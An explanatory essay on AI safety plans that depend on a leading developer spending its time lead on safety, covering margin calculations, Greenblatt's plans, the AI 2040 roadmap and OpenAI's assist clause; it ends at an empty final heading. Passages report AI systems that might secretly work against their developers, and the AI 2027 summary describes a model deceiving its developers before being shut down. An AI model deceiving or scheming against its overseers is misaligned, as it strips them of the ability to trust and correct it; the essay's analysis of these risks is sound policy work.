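# AI safety plans that rely on the leading developer having time to spare

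## What a lead is and how it could be spent on safety

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the world's most capable AI systems, with several Chinese developers some way behind. They compete to stay at the frontier, which means the most capable systems that exist at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. Many researchers, including some who work at these companies, fear that future systems could escape human control or help people do great harm. To prevent this, developers need time to test a model for dangerous abilities, find out why it behaves as it does, guard it against theft and fix the problems they discover. A less careful developer may overtake one that stops to do all this properly. Several plans for building advanced AI safely therefore depend on the leading developer having a large enough head start to slow down when the danger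 is greatest without being overtaken.

The people running the race describe the problem in much the same way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) put their dilemma as a choice between slowing down at the risk of falling behind and pressing ahead at the risk of losing control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. One might hope that AI systems will soon do the safety research themselves, and do it fast. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks this would help a great deal, but points out that it would still matter how much time those systems had. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic and writes there for himself.)

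A developer's lead is the time a follower would need to match what the leading developer can do now. To spend a lead, or "burn" it in Carlsmith's phrase, is to slow or stop capability work while ahead and use the time for safety. Carlsmith contrasts this with dropping out of the race, where a developer slows down even though it will fall behind. It might drop out because it finds the risk of continuing unacceptable or because it wants to ease the pressure on everyone else, and it can keep publishing safety research afterwards. But the companies still racing continue to pose the danger it wanted to avoid. A developer that burns a lead is still ahead when it resumes capability work, though its time is short: "you only have as much time as your lead has bought you".

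How much time the leading developer needs depends on the safety tax, which is the time, money or performance a developer gives up to build a system safely. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which summarises work with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, formalises this as a competition in which each developer divides its spending between safety and performance. Spending on safety lowers the chance of a disaster, while spending on performance makes the developer more competitive.

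A developer can sometimes put more computing power into safety without giving up any lead. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan modelled a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the extra computing power for safety comes out of capability research, new capabilities arrive later. If it comes out of what customers would have used, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, but customers get less service. In simulations where development at full speed had a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, taking computing power from customers, most of it early on, cut the chance to 51 percent. That was within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research. The model assumes that the company's supply of computing power is already committed.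 A real company that needs this year's sales to pay for next year's chips might lose some of its lead.

### Whose lead, and over whom

Outsiders usually compare developers by their released models, because they can test only those. A plan to spend a lead depends on all the models developers have, including unreleased ones, which can be much more capable. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported a fear among staff at both companies that their unreleased models were too dangerous to release. If so, the companies can do more than their public models show.

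Even the leader may misjudge its lead, because it doesn't know its rivals' unreleased models. Suppose it compares its best internal model with a rival's best public one and finds a gap of four months. If the rival finishes its models three months before releasing them, the true lead is about one month. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the delay between finishing a model and releasing it to grow, which would make this mistake more likely. Patel adds that when progress speeds up, the same number of months means a bigger difference in ability. The leader's models could therefore pull further ahead in ability even as its lead in months shrank.

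The length of a lead also depends on which follower it is measured against. Suppose a company is two months ahead of a domestic rival and eight months ahead of the best foreign developer. If it slows down alone, it has two months at most. If its government makes both domestic companies slow down together, the foreign developer becomes their nearest competitor and they have eight months. In a November 2026 passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei estimated that the gap between American companies seldom exceeds a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months.

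Plans differ a good deal depending on which of these leads they rely on. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, allowed one to three years for a plan in which the US government secures the lead, and two to nine months for one in which the leading company has only its own lead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* gives the company's plan a similar range of one to twelve months, and the developer that finally overtakes the leader may be American or foreign. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that a large American lead would also strengthen efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety, and it wanted tighter limits on chips and on the copying of American models to keep that lead.

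### How much of a lead a developer can give up

No sensible leader would plan to use up its whole lead. Its estimate may be wrong, and it will want to be some distance ahead when it starts again, in case a rival makes a sudden advance. What remains is the margin, the part of a lead that a developer can give up without being overtaken:

margin = estimated lead − error in the estimate − reserve

Say a developer believes that it is four months ahead, could be wrong by two months either way, and wants to keep one month in reserve. The margin it can count on is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 month. With a three-month lead and the same error and reserve, it would have no margin. Modest changes in the gaps between developers can therefore matter a lot to these plans, because the error and the reserve do not necessarily shrink when the lead does.

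How long a pause the margin will cover depends on what the follower does in the meantime. A follower that relies entirely on its own research closes the gap by a month for every month the leader stands still. A follower that gets part of its progress by copying the leader slows down too, because the leader is producing nothing new to copy. If *k* is the share of the follower's progress that depends on copying, then a pause of *d* months costs the leader

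lead lost = *d* × (1 − *k*)

and the longest pause it can afford is the margin divided by (1 − *k*). In the example, that is one month when *k* is 0 and two months when *k* is 0.5. The table shows how much lead would remain if the estimate had been two months too high, so that the developer was really only two months ahead at the start.

| Length of pause | Lead remaining if *k* = 0 | Lead remaining if *k* = 0.5 |
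|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 1.5 months |
| 2 months | none | 1 month |
| 3 months | overtaken by 1 month | 0.5 months |

A developer that pauses for two months because it believes *k* is 0.5 could lose both its margin and its reserve if *k* is really 0.

The same calculation works for a slowdown. A developer that runs at half speed for two months loses one month of progress, so *d* is 1.

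There are good reasons to think *k* is above zero between the United States and China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Eli Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argued that an American slowdown would slow China as well, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. (Distilling a model means training another one on its outputs.) *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the right question is what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down. It divides Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, which includes distillation, espionage, smuggled chips, purchased training environments and the help that Chinese researchers get from American models.

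Not all of that belongs in *k*. Smuggled chips would keep arriving and remain useful while American developers paused. Copying would also continue at first, because a follower several months behind still has plenty to learn from the models the leader has already built. So *k* is probably low at the start of a pause and rises as the follower runs out of things to copy. For a pause of a few weeks, it seems safer to assume a value near zero.

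Copying can also destroy a lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China could make up most of it overnight by stealing a model or the methods behind it. A leader that pauses therefore loses little ground to a follower that depends heavily on copying, but could lose most of its lead if that follower can reach an unguarded model. Parrack would use part of the time gained from a slowdown to improve security. He also doubts that months of research are the best measure of the American advantage, which in his view rests on a much larger supply of computing power. That supply would let American developers rebuild a lead after using some of it, a possibility that the formula above leaves out.

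### Training, internal use and release

A developer can hold a model back at three points. It can put off training the model, train it but keep its own researchers from using it, or use it internally and delay the public release. A month's delay uses up more lead at some of these points than at others. The *d* in the formula is the progress the developer loses, which may be much less than the length of the delay.

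In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security around its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported a modeled estimate that the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thought slightly too low. The effect was small because Anthropic continued its research and could use what it learned during the delay in the later run. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Anthropic gained six weeks for work it had to finish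 before that run, such as securing the weights, while barely reducing its lead or delaying dangerous capabilities.

Delaying internal use slows a developer's own research, because AI systems now do a good deal of the work of building their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. A developer that keeps its newest model out of its research has to build the next one with older tools, and the lost progress adds up if it does this every time. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) distinguish two versions of the rule. Under a lag, a developer may do AI research only with models that are at least a certain age, or with models no more capable than those it had that long ago. Under a freeze, it may not use any model above a fixed level of capability for AI research.

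Amodei's proposal is a kind of lag, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a significantly more capable model may not help to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimated what each would do if it applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
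|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These medians have wide ranges, and the estimates for the longer period rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, the estimated setback from a two-week wait is several times that from the six-week training delay, in large part because the wait would apply to model after model, while Anthropic postponed only one training run.

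Delaying a public release may not reduce a developer's lead at all. The developer loses sales, and perhaps customers, but its researchers still have the model. Patel notes that the work a release requires, including misuse filters, extra training for everyday tasks, legal work and arrangements with cloud providers, slows a company's internal research. A company that skips the release can move the people who would have done this work to the next model. It also gives its rivals nothing new to distil. Thibault Sottiaux, who runs OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that the company's Astra model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before general release, and that it had let the company bring some plans forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quoted the post as an example of how the best laboratories gain from using their models first. Sottiaux was describing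 product plans, so the six months don't measure OpenAI's lead, but his post suggests that an unreleased model can help a developer pull ahead.

A company that withholds a model from the public on safety grounds has not necessarily spent any of its lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. But a company can lose some of its commercial lead while its researchers stay just as far ahead. Patel would tie internal use to release by forbidding a company to build a successor with any model that the public has not had for at least 90 days. A rival could then do AI research with the released model while its maker waited, so Patel suggests that released models might refuse such work.

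The plans disagree about who should have the lead and what they should do with it. One plan is for a careful developer to gain a lead and use it when development becomes dangerous. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that the company would stop competing with a safer project that was close to success and would help it instead. Anthropic has tried to stay at the frontier and influence what other developers do. Several companies have promised to pause or add safeguards when their models reach stated levels of danger. Other plans rely on the United States' lead over China. Opponents of all these plans argue that no lead will be long enough and that developers and governments must agree to slow down together.

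## The case for winning a lead and spending it at the dangerous point

People who want a careful developer to win a lead believe that somebody will build dangerously capable AI whatever any one company does. If a careful company refuses to compete, it leaves first place to a company that worries less about the danger and has less reason to stop when the danger comes. If the careful company competes and gets ahead, it can use its lead at that point to find out whether its systems are safe and fix them if they aren't. It can then use those systems to help protect everyone against less careful developers.

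Another attraction is that few people have to agree. A treaty needs governments that will check on one another, and an industry-wide slowdown needs rivals to keep a bargain, but spending a lead needs only one company's leaders to be willing. They have to choose the moment well because they can spend each month of lead only once, and much of the thinking behind these plans is about when that moment comes.

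### The front-runner's advantage

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) asked whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people could use it to dominate the world. Bostrom called enough superiority to do so a "decisive strategic advantage", a term that *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* traces to the book. A head start of months might be enough, because the leader could use that time to keep other projects from ever catching up. It would then be what he called a "singleton", a single power with no effective rival.

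Whether a lead of a few months is enough depends on how fast AI is improving. If a system goes from human ability to far beyond it in a few weeks, a rival three months behind will not have reached human level by the time the leader has finished, but a three-month lead hardly matters if the same progress takes ten years.

Critics doubted that AI would improve as quickly as Bostrom described. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) summarized their view in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* before answering it. They argued that sudden jumps in technology are rare and that one project is unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world combined. They thought AI would more likely spread as the Industrial Revolution did, with several rivals always close behind the leader and ready to join forces against it.

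Kokotajlo replied that a leader could gain a decisive advantage even if progress was continuous. If AI made technology advance ten times faster, a three-year lead could be enough, and if it made technology advance a hundred times faster, a lead of 0.3 years could be enough, because each would equal about thirty years of progress at the old pace. The leader would have to keep some of its discoveries secret, and the argument would fail if leaks also became ten or more times faster.

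These arguments are about what a leader could do to its rivals. The safety plan uses the same lead to give the leader time, and a lead big enough for one purpose may be too small for the other. In Kokotajlo's fastest case, a leader four months ahead might be unbeatable as long as it kept going. But if it stopped for four months to check its work while the follower kept going, it could lose its whole lead.

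### Karnofsky's Magma

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote several posts on what a careful company should do with a lead. He imagines a company called Magma, a name he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma has good reason to think that within a year it can build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable.

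Karnofsky assumed that lead and did not try to show that a real company would have it. He also did not expect the whole scenario to take place within the lead, since Magma would try to stay ahead as it went along.

Magma may cause a catastrophe if it deploys a powerful system that picked up dangerous aims in training, but if it holds back, a less careful company may cause one. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger every runner, so a careful runner has to stay ahead of the reckless ones without stepping on a mine.

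At first Magma puts most of its effort into making its own systems safe and protecting them from theft. It also looks for deals with its rivals, even a merger, so that neither side has to hurry. Karnofsky thought a clear lead would make such deals easier. Companies in 2022 had very different ideas about which of them would matter in the end, and a company that expects to win has little reason to bargain.

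The next phase begins when Magma has a system that is both very powerful and reliably safe, while less careful developers are still at work. Magma uses its safe systems to find cheaper safety methods that others can adopt, and keeps improving its own AI so that the world's most capable systems remain safe. It can stop worrying about its position only when careless developers no longer pose much of a threat. Magma therefore needs its lead first to slow down while it makes its systems safe, and then to stay ahead of developers who have not done the same.

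Karnofsky acknowledged that this might fail in several ways. Safety methods that work on the first powerful systems may stop working on later ones, just when Magma has to keep advancing. Dangerous systems might do catastrophic damage even if safe ones had several times their resources. Careless developers might also spend more and pull ahead. Even if a safe system took only 10 percent more effort to build than a dangerous one, at least one of the many developers might not make that effort.

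For these reasons Karnofsky gave Magma a partner, an imagined international agency that would track every major project and press companies to take precautions. If that was not enough, it would urge governments to suppress dangerous development altogether. He did not think the time was right in 2022 to push for a real regulator, but he wanted people to start preparing for one. His plan therefore requires more cooperation than the simplest version of the argument, in which one good company wins the lead and then slows down.

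### How political will sets the time available

Greenblatt made the time for safety depend on political will, which is roughly how much governments and companies are prepared to give up to avoid losing control of AI. His 2025 scheme ranks the possibilities from the most will to the least:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
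| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading company | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company, with limited computing power | Almost none |

He added a Plan E for a world in which hardly anyone makes a serious effort and the main task is to create some political will. His estimate of the risk of AI takeover rises from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E.

A company might have the same technical lead under Plan D as under Plan C, but under Plan D its leaders won't spend it, so a few worried employees have to do what they can while capability work continues. Under Plan C the leaders will spend the lead, but they have only their own company's lead to use. If they could persuade the US government to act, they would have roughly four to six times as long.

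Greenblatt still thought that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, after weighing both how likely each situation was and how dangerous it would be. That leaves the leaders and staff of AI companies with a great deal of responsibility, because if governments do not act in time, the safety work that gets done will depend on what these people are prepared to do with a few months or less.

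### Plan C from preparation to handoff

The fullest version of Plan C is an alignment roadmap published as a supplement to *AI 2040*. The main scenario of *AI 2040* follows Plan A, and one of its writers notes that the roadmap assumes much less lead time. The roadmap's range is one to twelve months, while Karnofsky gave Magma at least six. The company in the roadmap is responsible, and its leaders are willing to slow down for several months, but they lean towards pressing on and would accept a large risk of AI takeover to improve their chances of winning.

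The plan has four phases:

1. **Preparation.** This phase has already begun. It lasts until AI makes the labour that goes into AI research about three times as productive.
2. **Mitigation and elicitation.** AI systems are now capable enough that they might secretly work against their developer, and useful enough to speed up safety research a great deal. The company goes on building better ones while it guards against the danger and gets as much safety work out of them as it can.
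3. **Pause.** The company stops improving general capabilities and spends most of its lead on making its systems trustworthy.
4. **After the handoff.** AI systems take over the work of developing their successors, keeping them safe and making strategic decisions.

By default, the pause begins when the company's AI systems are capable enough to take over AI development and safety research, whether or not people can trust them to do so. Systems this capable may still be badly misaligned, so the company uses the pause to find out whether they are and, if so, to fix the problem.

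The company waits this long because a month's pause produces more safety research later than earlier. Suppose its lead lets it stop for three months. Its safety researchers would do nine months' worth of work in that time if AI made them three times as fast, and thirty months' worth if the company waited until AI made them ten times as fast. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a separate plan for a company also called Magma, relies on a similar calculation, in which eight months at ten times the usual speed would contain about six years of progress. Researchers who wait also get to study systems closer to the ones they fear.

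The argument works only if the risk on the way to the threshold is fairly low compared with the risk beyond it, and if the company can keep control of systems that may be plotting against it. The systems must also not be much worse at the conceptual side of safety research than at improving AI. If they are, they will not be ready to take over that safety work until they are already speeding up AI research enormously, and the company would begin its pause with far more dangerous systems.

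There is usually little to gain from going past the threshold before stopping. People have to understand the research before they can rely on it, so even with smarter systems, progress would be limited by how fast people can absorb the results.

The company should not use up its whole lead on the pause, because its AI systems will need some of it after the handoff. They have to build safe successors while rivals are still racing, and building them carefully may take longer. Suppose the company has one month of lead left and careful development runs at 80 percent of a rival's speed. Its lead then shrinks by a fifth of a month every month, and the rival catches up after five months.

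Five months might be enough. If the AI systems find a way to make their successors safe that takes little time or money, the company can give it away and its rivals will have little reason to refuse it. If safety still takes a lot of either, a rival in a hurry won't use the method. The company's systems would then have to stay ahead of everyone else, or governments would have to make the others adopt the safe methods or stop. The company's reserve therefore has to cover the period after the handoff as well as a sudden advance by a rival.

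The company should stop sooner in three cases. The first is if it expects to lose control of its systems before they reach the threshold, although under the roadmap it would generally accept some of that risk to have more time at the end. The second is if its lead is so large that it can pause twice, which is unlikely under Plan C. The third is if Chinese developers make most of their progress from stolen American models and algorithms (a *k* close to 1). American companies that slow down together early would then lose almost nothing. They could go only as fast as China would go unaided, and have more time at every stage.

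In other cases the company might keep building more capable systems for longer, either because it has a reliable way to keep them from scheming or because its research is limited by what its AI can do rather than by how many people can check the results. A safety team under Plan D may have no choice, since it can't make the company stop and has to work with whatever the company builds.

A short lead also rules out some alternatives to handing over control. One is whole brain emulation, running copies of human minds on computers so that people could keep up with AI. The roadmap's very tentative estimate is that this might take three to five years even with a huge amount of AI labour, so a company with a few months to spare could not wait for it.

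The company can, however, try to get more time. During the second and third phases, it would use AI to develop better ways of checking that countries keep their agreements, and to produce demonstrations of danger that might persuade governments to act. If that worked, the company could end up in Plan B or even Plan A, with years available instead of the months it had expected.

The roadmap describes itself as a very rough draft and says that its most likely outcome is arguably takeover by misaligned AI, because a few months are too short to make anyone confident in the result. It also says that a real company would probably not follow the plan, but would rush past the thresholds and hand over control without ever deciding to, as its staff became too slow to keep track of what the AIs were doing.

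### Letting a rival go first

One option in the roadmap is for the leading company to drop out of the race and put everything it has into safety research that the new leader could use. Governments might also take the company's warnings more seriously after such a sacrifice. The roadmap treats with suspicion the usual objection that a careless rival wouldn't use the research well, because that is a convenient belief for a leading company. It considers dropping out politically unrealistic because chief executives will push to stay in front, though the choice may look obviously right in hindsight.

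*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* treats a long pause agreed among developers as the best outcome and stepping back alone as the last resort. Whether a company should step back alone depends mainly on its position in the race. A company among the leaders may gain a lot by staying in, while one that is falling behind has less to lose by leaving.

A leader may also discover that it isn't the best company to go first. Suppose it begins with a 10 percent chance of building a system it could trust with the future, and its nearest rival has a 4 percent chance. Thorough tests would usually show the leader that its system was not good enough, and its estimate of its chances might then fall below 4 percent. If it believed the tests, it would do better to let the rival try.

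### The slowdown in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), shows a leader trying to spend a lead that is too short. At first OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. DeepCent, the best Chinese developer, is about six months behind in mid-2026 but only two months behind by August 2027, after Chinese spies have stolen one of OpenBrain's models.

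At that point, AI speeds up algorithmic research 25-fold at OpenBrain and 10-fold at DeepCent. At those rates, DeepCent would need more than two months to repeat what OpenBrain can do in two. That advantage helps with safety only if OpenBrain is willing to stop.

In September OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. The team wants to shelve it and use an older model to design something more trustworthy. Managers are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a pause could hand the lead to China. The company keeps going until a whistleblower tells the press. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down, and in the slowdown ending the vote is six to four in favor.

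The researchers use the time to show that Agent-4 has been deceiving them, shut it down and build a replacement called Safer-1. People can follow the new model's reasoning, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. OpenBrain has spent October training a model less capable than the one it had in September, and DeepCent is catching up.

The US government then effectively closes the AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and has them sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. An earlier government plan to take over rivals' data centres would have raised OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent, compared with DeepCent's 10 percent. So OpenBrain begins the slowdown with a two-month lead, but can continue it only because the government gives it another advantage. In Greenblatt's terms, the company starts close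 to Plan C and needs Plan B to complete the slowdown.

The writers do not recommend this ending. They think slowing down was a better choice than racing on, but they disagree with much of what happens afterwards. Kokotajlo's team has since proposed Plan A, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe in their introduction to an interview with him as about a decade of slower and more open development.

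### Whether aiming for a lead speeds up the race

A company that tries to win a lead has to build more capable AI, which gives its rivals a reason to hurry. It may also attract investors to the field and show competitors what is possible. If this speeds everyone up, the world reaches the dangerous point sooner and with less preparation, and the company's lead may be no longer than before.

Karnofsky answered this in a later post, where he disclosed that his wife was co-founder and president of Anthropic and had large holdings in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He thought a careful company could keep its effect on the race small by releasing nothing more advanced than its competitors had already released, and still make good profits. He also thought most of the people pushing AI forward did not care much about catastrophic risk, so they would not slow down just because a careful company stayed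 out. If the company joined the race and got several months ahead, he believed, it could use the first AI systems of about human ability to do a huge amount of safety research.

*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* defends early speed more directly. It argues that until AI makes AI research more than about three times as fast, pushing ahead does little harm and slowing down gains little. The company should therefore advance at close to full speed and avoid safety work that would slow it by more than about 5 percent. Meanwhile, it should prepare whatever takes longest, above all the security it will need against foreign governments. After that point, the reasons to slow down grow stronger as its systems improve. On this view, a company that slows down early uses up time that would have been far more useful later.

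Both replies have merit, but Karnofsky's advice about releases offers less protection now that companies use unreleased models to build the next ones. A company could follow it fully and still advance the frontier in private, and rivals that suspected this would have good reason to speed up.

Another weakness of the advice to go fast early and slow down late is that a careful company following it looks just like a reckless one for years. Karnofsky conceded that until AI systems are dangerous enough to threaten everyone, a company can always argue that it must move quickly now to stay relevant and do good later. He saw no foolproof way to tell whether to trust anyone who argues this.

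## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist a safer rival

A developer that has fallen behind can give the leader more time by no longer competing. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival, and to assist it, if that rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The promise is one sentence in the company's charter, a short statement of the principles it follows in pursuing its mission. Commentators usually call it the assist clause or the merge-and-assist clause.

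### The promise and the worry behind it

OpenAI's mission concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The company feared that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

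That same year, OpenAI's staff heard how such a race might start when Elon Musk, one of the founders, told them he was leaving the board because Tesla planned to speed up its own AI work. Joshua Achiam, who was at the meeting, later testified that Musk was unhappy with OpenAI's progress toward overtaking DeepMind and wanted to move faster on his own. According to Local News Matters, Achiam recalled several safety staff had questioned Musk about the implications.

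The promise follows from OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, whoever builds it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Although OpenAI meant to be ready to stop competing, it also wrote in the charter that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

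One objection is that the promise covers only the end of the race. Until then, OpenAI may speed up its rivals, as any company seeking a lead may, and withdrawing late can't recover the lost time. Withdrawing late may still prevent the most dangerous part of the race, which is what OpenAI said it was worried about.

### How much time one withdrawal frees

When the second-placed developer drops out, the third-placed developer becomes the leader's nearest competitor. Suppose company A is one month ahead of B and seven months ahead of C, and B has made OpenAI's promise. As in the earlier example, A's estimate of its lead could be wrong by two months, and A wants to keep one month in reserve. With B in the race, A has no margin. Once B leaves, A's lead is seven months and its margin is 7 − 2 − 1 = 4 months.

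Now suppose that there are five developers, and that B, C, D and E are 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 months behind A.

| Number of developers at the start | Who has withdrawn | A's lead | A's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Nobody | 1 month | None |
| Three | B | 7 months | 4 months |
| Five | Nobody | 1 month | None |
| Five | B | 1.5 months | None |
| Five | B and C | 2 months | None |
| Five | B, C and D | 3 months | None |

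If B withdraws from the larger field, A's lead grows by about two weeks. Even if C and D also leave, the possible error and the reserve use up all the time A has gained. A could safely slow down only if all four followers stopped, which would take something close to an industry-wide agreement.

The effect also depends on which developer keeps the promise. If C withdraws from the field of three, A's lead is still one month, because B is still one month behind. The seven-month lead that A gets when B leaves may not last, since B's customers, investors and researchers might move to C and help it catch up.

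Besides giving A time, B can lend it researchers. Suppose A's own staff would need six months to make its system safe, longer than the four-month margin in the first example. If B's researchers join them and raise their output by half, the work takes 6 ÷ 1.5 = 4 months and just fits within the margin. This assumes that the work can be divided neatly among more people, which is often not true of research.

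B's help could also matter in the crowded field if it came early enough. If B's computing power let A advance 25 percent faster than the others, A would gain three months on them in a year. Its lead over C would grow from 1.5 months to 4.5, giving it a margin of a month and a half. A promise that takes effect two years before AGI leaves time for this. However, A would be advancing the frontier faster, and the remaining developers might respond by joining forces too.

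### Deciding that a rival qualifies

OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a rival was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", so presumably OpenAI would. Its leaders would have to conclude that a competitor deserved to win, when their jobs, wealth and view of themselves as the careful ones would all give them reasons to conclude otherwise. The charter gives the rival no way to invoke the promise.

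The wording requires only that the rival be careful enough, not that it be safer than OpenAI. This makes sense, because one slightly less careful developer with time to spare may be less dangerous than two careful ones racing each other. The promise also covers any "project", which could include a government programme or a foreign company.

Closeness is harder to judge than the two-year example suggests. If a rival is three months ahead of OpenAI, it will come within two years of AGI only three months before OpenAI does. With a one-month lead, the rival would be close to AGI while OpenAI was not for only one month. Nobody can forecast AGI that precisely, especially for a rival with unreleased models. Once both companies are within two years, whether the promise applies depends on how one reads "before we do". OpenAI could say that it was just as close as the rival and had no duty to stop.

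OpenAI also gave this trigger only as an example, writing that a typical one "might be" better-than-even odds, so it could wait for stronger evidence or act on weaker evidence. It did not say whether "success" meant building AGI at all or building it safely. A rival might have a 60 percent chance of the first and a 20 percent chance of the second.

### What assisting would involve

Tech Brew describes the clause as requiring OpenAI to donate its resources to the rival. These could include computing power, money, researchers, security staff or model weights, and the fullest version would be a merger. OpenAI might also stop training new models but keep selling its existing ones, and use the income to help. It would then have to agree with the rival on whether it had "stopped competing" while still selling a rival product.

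The closest thing to a real attempt came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the board had approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about merging the two companies, as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. According to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said in a deposition that Anthropic was at first excited by the idea. The talks soon collapsed over what Sutskever called "practical obstacles". Marketing AI Institute thinks these probably involved both companies' agreements with investors. It also notes that Helen Toner, then a board member, disputes Sutskever's statement that she suggested the merger.

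When OpenAI's board discussed the merger, it was looking for a new chief executive, not responding to a rival nearing AGI, so the episode did not test the clause. It does show how hard a hurried merger would be. A board can transfer chips and code, but it can't make unwilling researchers join another company. According to a news summary, Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, OpenAI's entire executive team was threatening to resign at the time.

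### Investors and competition law

Amodei, who now runs a competing company, worked at OpenAI when Microsoft made its first large investment there in 2019. thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes The New Yorker's account of the negotiations. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the clause at the top, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By this account, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman does not remember the exchange.

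A veto over mergers would not have prevented OpenAI from stopping its model training and sending a rival money or staff. But Microsoft had influence beyond the veto. Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control* quotes the British competition regulator as saying Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019.

On paper, the mission still came before investors. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* quotes an operating agreement under which the charter's principles took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set conditions for the change, and several of them bear on the clause:

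- The new company must publish the charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission.
- Its directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues.
- It needs written approval from the nonprofit that controls it before it can sell material assets, which might cover some ways of helping a rival.

These conditions would protect a board that wanted to keep the promise, provided that stopping to help a rival counts as a safety issue. If the directors treat it as a business decision, they can weigh the cost to shareholders. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained what "safety and security" covers. The definition will matter more if the company goes public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner.

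Competition law could also be an obstacle. In *AI & antitrust* (2021), Hua and Belfield examined fourteen kinds of cooperation between AI developers, including the assist clause, under European Union law. They concluded that several could infringe Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. According to an article in Lawfare, American developers fear that cooperating on safety would bring scrutiny from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission.

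A company that stops competing without making an agreement would probably face less legal risk than one that negotiates terms with the rival it is going to help. Article 101 allows exceptions for agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, but not for ones that could eliminate competition in much of the market. This limit is a problem for the assist clause because a withdrawal frees the most time when there are only two or three serious developers, which is also when it does the most damage to competition. Regulators have less reason to object when there are many developers, but the withdrawal then achieves much less.

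### Whether rivals met the conditions in 2026

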